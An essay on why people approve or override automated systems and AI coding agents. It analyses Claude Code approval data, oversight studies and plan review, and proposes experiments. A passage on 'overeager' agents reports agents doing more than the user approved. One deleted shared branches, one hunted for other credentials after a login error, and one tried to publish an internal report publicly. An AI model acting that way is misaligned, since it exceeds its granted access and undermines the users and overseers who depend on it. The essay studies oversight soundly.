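With a delay, operators sent fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected, but they found fewer targets because their information was out of date. When the screen compensated for the outdated information, they sent about nine fewer commands than operators without a delay, and the number of targets they found did not differ significantly. Many of the commands people send when they see an immediate response may therefore achieve little, although a modest benefit could easily go undetected in an experiment with 21 people.

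Waiting can also help because the robots are already moving in a useful direction. Suppose a swarm starts bunched together and sets off to form a line 100 meters long. Every second, it closes a tenth of the gap between its current length and its target length. As it sets off, the operator decides the line should be only 40 meters long, give or take a meter.

| Operator sends the new command | Length of the line at that moment | Total time to reach 40 meters, within a meter |
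|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 meters | 36 seconds |
| After 5 seconds | 41 meters | 5 seconds |
| After 20 seconds | 88 meters | 57 seconds |

If the operator sends the command at once, the swarm slows down as it approaches 40 meters. If the operator waits five seconds, the swarm is still moving quickly towards 100 meters when it reaches 41, and the new command then keeps it there. Waiting 20 seconds is worse than acting at once, because the line grows much too long and has to shrink again.

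Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this effect exists for a class of systems with similarly simple rules of motion, and showed how to calculate the best moment for a command. People are not good at judging this moment by eye. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to come close to it, and that they can do better when the display makes the swarm's progress towards agreement easier to see. This suggests that some people give commands too early because they don't understand the swarm, rather than because they dislike waiting.

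An AI agent's work, like a swarm's, can look worse halfway through than it will at the end. An engineer who checks on an agent while it copies backup snapshots to another disk may see that files are missing and restart the job, even though the copy would have finished ten minutes later.

### Distrust, control and private knowledge

People may also override automated systems because they distrust algorithms. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment relevant to this explanation. The economist Marina Chugunova and the legal scholar Daniela Sele asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a math test, using short profiles of them. The students could get an estimate from either a person or a statistical model. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that both were equally accurate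 on average.

When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% of those who delegated the decision preferred the model. When they could adjust it, the preference for the model rose by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the estimates less accurate. Students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worse estimates, they tended to change them by less, which is the opposite of what we would want from a person who is there to catch serious mistakes.

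Distrust of algorithms doesn't explain these results well, since most students preferred the model and adjusted its estimates less often than a person's. A wish for control better explains why more students chose the model when they could adjust its estimates. It may also explain some of the adjustments, but students could have made those because they thought they could do better. Students who could adjust the estimates were more confident in their predictions.

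Fildes and Goodwin describe a similar problem, the illusion of control, among company forecasters. Adjusting a forecast takes skill and effort, so people can come to believe they have some control over demand, even when sales change at random. They then make more adjustments, which strengthens the belief.

Wanting control overlaps with action bias but isn't the same thing. Someone who wants control may be satisfied with a stop button they never press, while someone with a bias towards doing things personally will want to press it. Supervisors may need the button either way, because some overrides prevent serious losses. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that put a textbook on sale for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01. Many small sellers lost up to £100,000 from the second mistake. Anyone who knew what the products were worth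 could have seen that these prices were wrong.

### How to tell whether an override is action bias

Counting overrides, such as how often people interrupt their coding agents, can't separate these explanations. Fear of blame can also distort the count, because people who expect criticism for rejecting a machine's advice, as doctors might, could override it too rarely. To isolate action bias, researchers could compare two versions of a forecasting task. In one, the software's forecast takes effect unless the forecaster changes it to a particular alternative figure. In the other, the alternative takes effect unless the forecaster switches back to the software's forecast. The table shows how we would expect forecasters with different motives to behave.

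| Forecaster's motive | When the software's figure is in place | When the alternative is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusts the software | Changes it | Leaves it |
| Knows something that supports the alternative | Changes it | Leaves it |
| Trusts the software | Leaves it | Changes it |
| Wants to do something | Changes it | Changes it |

None of the experiments above made this comparison. The test would also need a second step, because distrust and private knowledge would lead to the same choices. Researchers could withhold any information that the software lacks and tell some forecasters that a colleague produced the figure. Forecasters who distrust algorithms should accept the figure more readily if they think it came from a colleague. The covariance calculation would also help, since changes based on real knowledge should correct the software's errors, while changes made just to act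 should be mostly unrelated to them.

In both versions, boredom or a wish to look useful could still lead someone to make a change. Both are plausible causes of action bias rather than alternatives to it. Researchers could test the role of boredom by giving people another task, and the wish to look useful by hiding their changes from managers. If the calling-card explanation is right, forecasters should make fewer small adjustments when nobody will see who made them.

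A similar test would work for AI agents. One group of engineers would watch an agent copy snapshots, knowing that it will continue unless they pause it. Another group would find the same job on a routine pause that lasts until morning unless they resume it. If the percentage who pause it in the first group plus the percentage who resume it in the second is clearly more than 100%, that would be evidence of a preference for stepping in.

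## How people answer requests to approve single actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before each command or change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March, put the figure at 93%. Users refuse less often than we might expect, given how forecasters and vehicle operators kept adjusting automated systems.

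We can learn little from the 97% approval rate about how carefully people handle danger. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses every dangerous request and nothing else, would approve 99.9%, which is more than Claude Code's users do. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 would be dangerous but users would refuse 3,000, so most refusals must have other reasons, such as a command that would work but isn't what the user wanted. The approval rate would still be 97% if users approved every dangerous request and refused 3,000 harmless ones.

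Dangerous requests seem to be rare. When Anthropic tested an automated reviewer, which checks actions in place of a person, on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, the reviewer blocked 0.4%. The company had collected only 52 real cases of agents doing more than the user asked for. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's public interface for developers are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Neither percentage measures the share of approval requests that are dangerous, because agents take many actions without asking.

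Users also decide in advance which requests they will see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. Many of the rules exempt both safe and risky commands. For example, a rule that allows any Python script covers deleting a folder as well as adding up a column of numbers. If people exempted only safe commands, the remaining requests would be riskier than average, and a 97% approval rate would be more worrying.

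### One dangerous command

Anthropic measured how people respond to danger in an experiment where it knew which request was dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the request.

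The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table, calculated from Anthropic's totals, shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed (5%), compared with 15% of the ones it blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

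Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people instead of tracking the same people as they tire. Testers who get through 50 requests may click faster than those who get through ten, and may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was random.

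The setting could have affected the results in either direction. People are usually more careful when they know that someone is evaluating them. But the testers had no files of their own to lose if they approved a destructive command, and they may have assumed that nobody would let a paid study destroy anything important. A developer protecting two years of work might refuse far more than 13.6%.

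Evidence from real projects is less direct. Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. Users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect the users and their work. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Still, the results suggest that serious wrongful approvals happen outside experiments.

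### Poor recognition or too little suspicion?

We can use the formulas for sensitivity and criterion to describe the testers' decisions. The share of harmful requests they refused, H, is 0.136. We also need F, the share of harmless requests they refused, which Anthropic doesn't report. As a rough stand-in, we can use the 3% of requests that users refuse in everyday work:

d' = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

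c = −½(−1.10 − 1.88) = 1.49

The testers' sensitivity is close to the 0.90 scored by Luis, the weaker of the two invented reviewers. Their criterion is much higher than his 0.83, so they leaned strongly towards approving.

The stand-in for the testers' rate of refusing harmless requests comes from other people answering requests about other commands, and some of those people refused for reasons unrelated to harm. If the testers refused 1% of harmless requests, their sensitivity was 1.23 and their criterion 1.71. If they refused 10%, the figures were 0.18 and 1.19. We therefore know little about how well they could recognize danger, but they leaned strongly towards approving whichever rate is right.

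A strong lean toward approving can be right if harmful requests are rare enough. If a harmful action does 100 times as much damage as a harmless one does good, a criterion of 1.49 is best for a reviewer with this sensitivity when about one request in 320 is harmful. If it does 10,000 times as much, which is plausible for a company's live database, the same criterion is best only when about one in 32,000 is harmful. We don't know how common harmful requests are, so we can't say that the lean is a bias.

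The formulas also assume that people look at every request. Suppose one tester in seven read the dangerous command and refused it, while the others approved it without looking. The refusal rate would be about the same, but a sensitivity of 0.78 would describe neither group.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. It could reflect lower sensitivity, a higher criterion or both, depending on how often testers refused harmless requests at each stage. The table shows three possibilities.

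| Refusals of harmless requests, early to late | Sensitivity, early to late | Criterion, early to late |
|---|---|---|
| Fell from 3% to 0.5% | 0.93 to 0.93 | 1.42 to 2.11 |
| Rose from 0.5% to 3% | 1.62 to 0.24 | 1.77 to 1.76 |
| Stayed at 3% | 0.93 to 0.24 | 1.42 to 1.76 |

In the first case, people refuse fewer requests of every kind, so only their criterion changes. In the second, they refuse more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones, so only their sensitivity changes. In the third, both change. All three cases produce the same fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic could help distinguish them by publishing how often the testers refused ordinary requests early and late in their sessions.

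Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both rates in the same people. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Six of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent's request to send the auditor a file sounded fine, but the agent had filled that file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

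Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The sensitivities and criteria in the table come from applying the same formulas to each group's combined decisions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
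| Details, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

When people had more information, they recognized harm better and were also less biased towards approving. Part of an apparent bias can therefore come from what the screen shows. If a request gives no sign of the harm it will do, reviewers will approve it as readily as a harmless one, and the formula partly counts this as a high criterion, meaning a bias towards approving. A general preference for action should stay about the same whichever screen people use.

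The difference between the last two screens is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the organized screen reduced approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the plainest screen, the volunteers refused a much larger share of harmful requests than Anthropic's testers did. The volunteers had no coding to do at the same time, and harmful requests were frequent enough to keep them suspicious.

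### From approving to interrupting

Many developers eventually stop answering requests one at a time. In Anthropic's February study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

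When people approve everything automatically, the agent no longer needs their consent for each action, but they can still stop it. Anthropic's interpretation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely. In manual mode, people can often refuse a request instead of interrupting the agent, so switching to automatic approval would raise the interruption rate even if they paid no more attention. Manual approval was also the default at the time, and some people may have preferred automatic approval all along but taken a while to change the setting. People who find the agent unreliable may also give up long before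 their 750th session.

Both trends are compatible with action bias. People may approve actions automatically because they want the world changed, and interrupt because they want to do something themselves. Their reasons for interrupting give a few clues about whether the interruptions were needed. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause and found that users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32%, responded to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and wanted to take the next step themselves in 7%. Some of the interruptions in this last group may have been needless, but a developer can have good reasons for deploying new software by hand.

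Anthropic's staff seem to intervene less when Claude needs less correction. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Haste, unreadable requests and unnoticed lapses

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

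Several interviewees blamed time pressure. One said that with a task due in three hours, they would read nothing and test the result later. Another complained about having to click something every ten seconds, which cancels out the speed that makes an agent worth using.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 39 seconds with the full log. At those speeds, a developer who answers 200 requests a day would spend almost an hour on them with the short description and more than two hours with the full log.

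Even a developer who has time to review a command may not be able to tell what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent act without asking.) The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of these, people had let actions run automatically, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets everything in the script run.

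A safe command and a disastrous one can differ by a single character. In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", a symbol that also stands for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. We can't use such reports to estimate how often approval requests mislead people, because nobody reports the commands that worked.

People may also believe they have checked something when they haven't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5.

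Few of the failures happened because participants did no extra checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the required tests, but it was often too general to reveal the problem. Some reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it.

Participants seemed more alert after an obvious failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with visibly failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a bad result may make supervisors more cautious about the next request but not about the one after that.

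These participants reviewed finished code, which gives people more to examine than a one-line request does. But if people can feel confident after checking code ineffectively for ten minutes, they can probably also feel confident after checking a request that way for ten seconds.

### Five explanations for high approval

Most of the 97% needs no psychological explanation, because most requests are probably harmless. This also gives people a reason not to read them. If one request in 10,000 would cause a loss of 100, reading a request prevents an average loss of at most 0.01, and a busy developer may reasonably decide this isn't worth 16 seconds. But this can't explain why the testers approved clearly dangerous commands, unless they didn't read them or they assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

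About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command when it appeared early in the session, and about 95% did after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue is consistent with this increase and with a third of practitioners saying they have become less careful. Tiredness during the session can account for at most about 12 of the 95 percentage points. Fatigue may play a larger role if people bring the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, but the experiment didn't measure that.

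Interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), show signs of automation bias. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and several trusted it most when they knew least about the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can check. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, so other workplaces may differ. In Anthropic's experiment, the request always seemed to come from the agent, so we can't tell whether testers would have approved the same command from a colleague.

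Pressure to finish the coding task could also have influenced the testers, since refusing a command interrupts the work. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. Such pressure is easy to confuse with action bias because approving is usually the fastest way to continue. If refusing were just as fast, the two could be distinguished, because a developer who only wanted to finish would have no reason to prefer approving.

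Action bias, like automation bias and pressure to finish, would make people approve from the first request, so it fits the 83%. The survey is some evidence against a strong, general action bias. Among the practitioners, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% said they are less likely to allow deletion than other actions. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read files than do other things. If people mainly wanted to see something change, we would expect them to be most willing to approve the requests that change the most. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents.

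People may be less cautious than they say. More than three-quarters of the practitioners said they are careful with risky requests, while 86% of the testers approved one. The two groups were different people in different settings. But Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also found that people had personally approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went through under one of three permission designs.

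The harmlessness of the requests explains most approvals in everyday use, but it doesn't explain why people approved dangerous commands that they had read and taken seriously. Tiredness within a session explains only a small part of the testers' approvals. Automation bias, pressure to finish, action bias and not reading the requests would all produce much the same results in these studies, because none of the studies varied the conditions that would distinguish them.

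### A mirror test for approval requests

Researchers could learn more from a test in which approving a request has opposite results for two groups of developers. Halfway through a coding task, an agent finds a folder of old test results. It asks one group for permission to delete the folder. For the other group, a cleanup script will delete the folder when the task ends, and the agent asks for permission to cancel the cleanup. Researchers tell everyone what the folder contains and what the disk space is worth, and pay a bonus based on the state of the files at the end, so a bad choice means a smaller bonus. Keeping or deleting the folder doesn't affect the rest of the task.

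If people choose by outcome, the two approval rates should add up to about 100%, as in the backup example. A higher total could reflect action bias, but it could also mean that people click without reading or trust the agent completely. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the test with changes that weaken each of the other explanations.

| Explanation | Change that should bring the total closer to 100% |
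|---|---|
| People assume that requests are harmless and don't read them | Warn them that some requests will do damage |
| Approval fatigue | Make the request early in the session |
| Automation bias | List "delete" and "keep" as options, without a recommendation |
| Pressure to finish | Remove the deadline and pay by the hour |
| Action bias | None of these |

The options should appear in random order with neither preselected, so that people who always press the same key don't distort the result. If the total stayed clearly above 100% after all four changes, action bias would be the most likely explanation.

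With 500 people in each group, chance would typically move the total by no more than about six percentage points in either direction. Anthropic's experiment was therefore large enough for a basic comparison, but testing the changes separately would take roughly 1,000 more people for each one.

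## How people judge an agent's whole plan

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Anthropic offers this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. That may be true, but the two rates don't measure the same thing.

A developer who rejects a plan may only want a better version of it, whereas refusing a command stops it from running. Anthropic doesn't say what it counts as a rejection. If it counts every rejected version of a plan, the rejection rate could be 39% even if users never stopped a task. For example, users who eventually approved a plan for each of 100 tasks could have seen about 164 versions and rejected 64 of them.

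People also have more to object to in a plan than in a single request. Suppose a developer objects to a random 3% of steps and rejects any plan that contains one of them. A 16-step plan has a 61% chance (0.97 to the 16th power) of containing none, so this developer would reject 39% of such plans without being any more careful than with single requests.

The approval rate also varies between systems. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper about a planning tool for coding agents, reports that engineers approved 82% of the plans from HULA, a system that needs their approval before it changes any files.

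### What a plan leaves out

Suppose the agent in the backup example proposes this plan:

1. Delete all snapshots older than 90 days.
2. Run tonight's backup again.
3. Confirm that the backup is complete.
4. Schedule the same deletion for every month.

An engineer asked to approve deleting one snapshot has to decide yes or no, but an engineer given a whole plan may wonder whether 90 days is the right limit and never consider whether to delete anything tonight. Each step also gives a reason for the others, because the deletion makes room for the backup. The plan lists only things to do, so it leaves out the option of doing nothing. The fourth step goes beyond the original request, but it looks like a tidy way to finish the job.

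People may struggle to think of alternatives once they have read a plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Like automation bias, this effect would favor any proposal, even a plan to wait.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed planned tasks with their agents to make sure the agents had identified the key requirements. An engineer who reads "every month" in a plan can object before the agent deletes anything. But *Waypoint* also describes people who treated the plan as a stand-in for the agent's work and assumed the agent had followed it, which left them with less code to review.

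That assumption is risky because plans omit details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the exact values the agent later gives to a command. The plan "Delete all snapshots older than 90 days" looks the same whether the agent will target the right disk or the wrong one.

### Trust in sound and flawed plans

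In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Its plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. About half the participants could edit each plan, and the rest had to accept it. The researchers also varied whether people could check and correct each action as the agent carried out the plan.

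Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The table covers the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans. The trust figures come from averages the paper reports, and the last column shows how often the agent succeeded without human help.

| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | People who trusted the plan | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% |
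| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 84% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 96% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of people trusted the flawed plans, and the same share trusted the sound ones. Their sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was therefore about zero.

This makes their judgement look worse than it was. The credit card plan usually worked despite a flaw. The trip plan was sound, but it usually failed because the agent then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The currency plan could never work as written, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent could take only one action per step. But the text included both transactions, so people could spot the problem only if they remembered a formatting rule from the tutorial.

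Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Some repaired the currency plan, which raised its success rate from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but on average, editing made all three sound plans worse. When the agent worked unaided after the planning stage, its success rate with the alarms was 95% if people had left the plan alone and 75% if they could edit it.

People may needlessly edit a sound plan because they want to do something, but He and colleagues had trained these participants to edit plans and paid them a small bonus for good ones, so they had reason to expect mistakes. Participants also deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. Some may just have found the plans too detailed, but the numbers fit the distinction between action by the supervisor and action by the agent, since a supervisor can satisfy an urge to do something by giving the agent less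 to do.

People who could correct single actions did better in the trip task. Among those who had to accept the plan, 23% ended up with a correct trip if they could step in later, compared with 6% if they couldn't.

Airline pilots have had similar trouble with proposals from automated systems. For *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had pilots fly simulated descents in which air traffic control's instructions contained conflicting goals or the automation carried them out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these problems and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected. An engineer who expects an AI agent's plan only to fix tonight's backup may likewise overlook a step that also deletes snapshots every month.

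### When the process looks reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants mostly reviewed finished work rather than plans awaiting approval, but they also had to judge a series of steps largely from the agent's own description, as people reviewing a plan do.

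In the first study, participants used the agent themselves and could edit its plans. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Reading the plan more carefully probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent wrote it before failing to find the price.

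In the second study, people used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

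Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that it "looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. A sensible list of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each one correctly, though a bad process is a good reason to doubt an answer.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new screen that listed requirements and assumptions and linked them to the record of the agent's work. Each participant judged four answers with the original screen and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

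| | Original screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Hedges' g expresses these differences in standard deviations. People caught wrong answers faster with the new screen (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they accepted a wrong answer, they were much more confident about it (g = 0.85). With so few participants, the true effects on speed and accuracy could be zero.

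Accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected no correct answers with the new screen and two with the original. They did not catch more errors, accepting 11 wrong answers with each screen. Their extra confidence may have come from the green check marks, which appeared beside every requirement that the agent reported as complete, even if the report was wrong.

Automation bias is a better explanation than action bias for why people accepted these answers. Action bias doesn't explain it, because the work was finished and accepting it led to no further action. If people accept plausible descriptions of finished work, they would probably accept plausible plans too, even without any preference for acting.

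### Harmless steps and hidden choices

A plan can do harm even if every step looks harmless. For example, an agent might move snapshots to a temporary disk in its first step and empty that disk in its fifth. Hossain and colleagues studied this problem with requests such as sending an auditor a file that the agent had filled with forbidden data several steps earlier. They argue that approval screens should be organized around consequences rather than individual actions.

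Their screen repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact action the agent is about to take. It then combines the relevant history into one statement, for example that the attachment comes from raw invoice data and the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind the statement and has to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

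As with the overall results, people made fewer mistakes with the new screen than with a log of the same facts, but the difference could be due to chance. When the harm came from a combination of steps, they approved 22 of 80 harmful requests with the screen and 29 of 80 with the log. In the longest tasks, with 12 steps, they approved 13 of 60 with the screen and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the harm depended on a chain running through several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either display, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

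A statement of consequences can also mislead people if it's wrong. The volunteers saw only correct statements, but the software that produces them sometimes misses violations. In a separate test, it detected 38 of 40 violations that were visible in a single action and 69 of 80 that came from a combination of steps. Reviewers might therefore get the least help with the hardest cases. Nobody has tested whether they would notice when a statement leaves something out.

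Agents also make many choices that they never point out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether AI monitors can find such choices. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the choice that the user should have confirmed. The best of eight models scored about 0.52 out of 1 for matching the correct answer.

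Three of the models, working from the raw records, found at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest. These results are for AI monitors, not people, and they leave out choices that no user noticed.

Some hidden choices can be seen as gaps in the plan before the agent starts. Sun and colleagues describe a plan that listed two goals for improving a system, accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases that the system finds), with no order of priority. A monitor pointed out the gap, and the user chose accuracy. The backup plan similarly leaves open what the agent should do with an old snapshot that contains the only copy of a file.

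### Do agents lean towards acting?

Supervisors who accept most plans will allow too much action if agents propose too much, even if the supervisors have no action bias. In its article on building an automated reviewer, Anthropic describes "overeager" behavior, in which an agent understands the goal and tries to help but does more than the user would approve. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on some code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another agent hit a login error and began searching for other passwords and keys instead of asking for permission.

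Anthropic's August post adds a case in which an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In each of these cases, stopping to ask would have been better than finding another way to continue. But the examples can't show that agents tend to act too readily, because the company was collecting cases of agents doing too much. An agent that stops too early does less visible harm, and perhaps nobody records it.

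Vague approvals make this behavior harder to catch. The automated reviewer missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 real cases of overeager behavior. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An approved plan could cause the same mistake. If the engineer approves a step called "free up disk space", the agent and an automated reviewer may treat this as permission to delete almost anything.

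In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a version of the mirror test that uses moral dilemmas rather than plans. They wrote 218 pairs of swapped scenarios. In one pair, a friend either waits for permission to put an injured deer out of its misery or will do so unless someone stops them.

The table shows results for five of the 13 models, followed by averages for the eight models in the main experiment. Here "yes" means acting, so a sum above 100% shows a lean towards acting, as in the earlier mirror tests.

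| Model | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | Sum of "yes" rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9% | 55.0% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5% | 17.9% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 6.0% | 103% |
| Grok 4.3 | 14.7% | 11.9% | 103% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.7% | 6.3% | 116% |
| Average of eight models | 6.2% | 30.0% | 76% |
| Same eight, after reasoning step by step | 14.3% | 14.0% | 100% |

Most of the models leaned towards not acting. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 leaned slightly towards acting, but chance could easily explain such small differences. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly leaned towards acting, answering "yes" to both questions in 47 scenarios and "no" to both in 13.

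The models' average lean disappeared when Lee and colleagues told them to reason step by step before answering, but some individual models shifted a lot. Gemma 3 12B, for example, went from a strong lean towards not acting (46%) to a lean towards acting (114%). This could matter for agents, which usually reason before they propose a plan.

The scenarios are unusually hard moral choices, so a model's answers about injured deer may not predict how it would plan to deal with a full disk. An agent also starts with a task to complete, which may push it towards acting more than a yes-or-no question does. None of the models tested is among the strongest available today.

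Researchers could test this by giving agents the backup problem twice, with and without the deletion already scheduled, and comparing their plans.

### The backup plan with other options

The engineer might judge the backup plan differently if it included alternatives to deletion. The table gives the expected values of four options, assuming a 2% chance that deletion would destroy an irreplaceable file. As before, a successful backup adds 1 to an option's value, losing a file subtracts 100 and checking subtracts 0.2. Moving the snapshots subtracts 0.1 for the time and disk space it uses.

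| Option | What the agent would do | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Leave everything as it is, miss tonight's backup and ask again in the morning | 0 |
| Check first | List any files that exist only in the snapshots, then delete the snapshots if there are none | 0.78 |
| Reversible trial | Move the old snapshots to another disk, run the backup and keep them for 30 days | 0.90 |
| Delete now | Delete the old snapshots and run the backup | −1.02 |

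The reversible trial is best here, but only if someone looks at the snapshots within the 30 days. Otherwise it just postpones the deletion and its risk. If moving the snapshots cost 0.3 instead of 0.1, checking first would be better.

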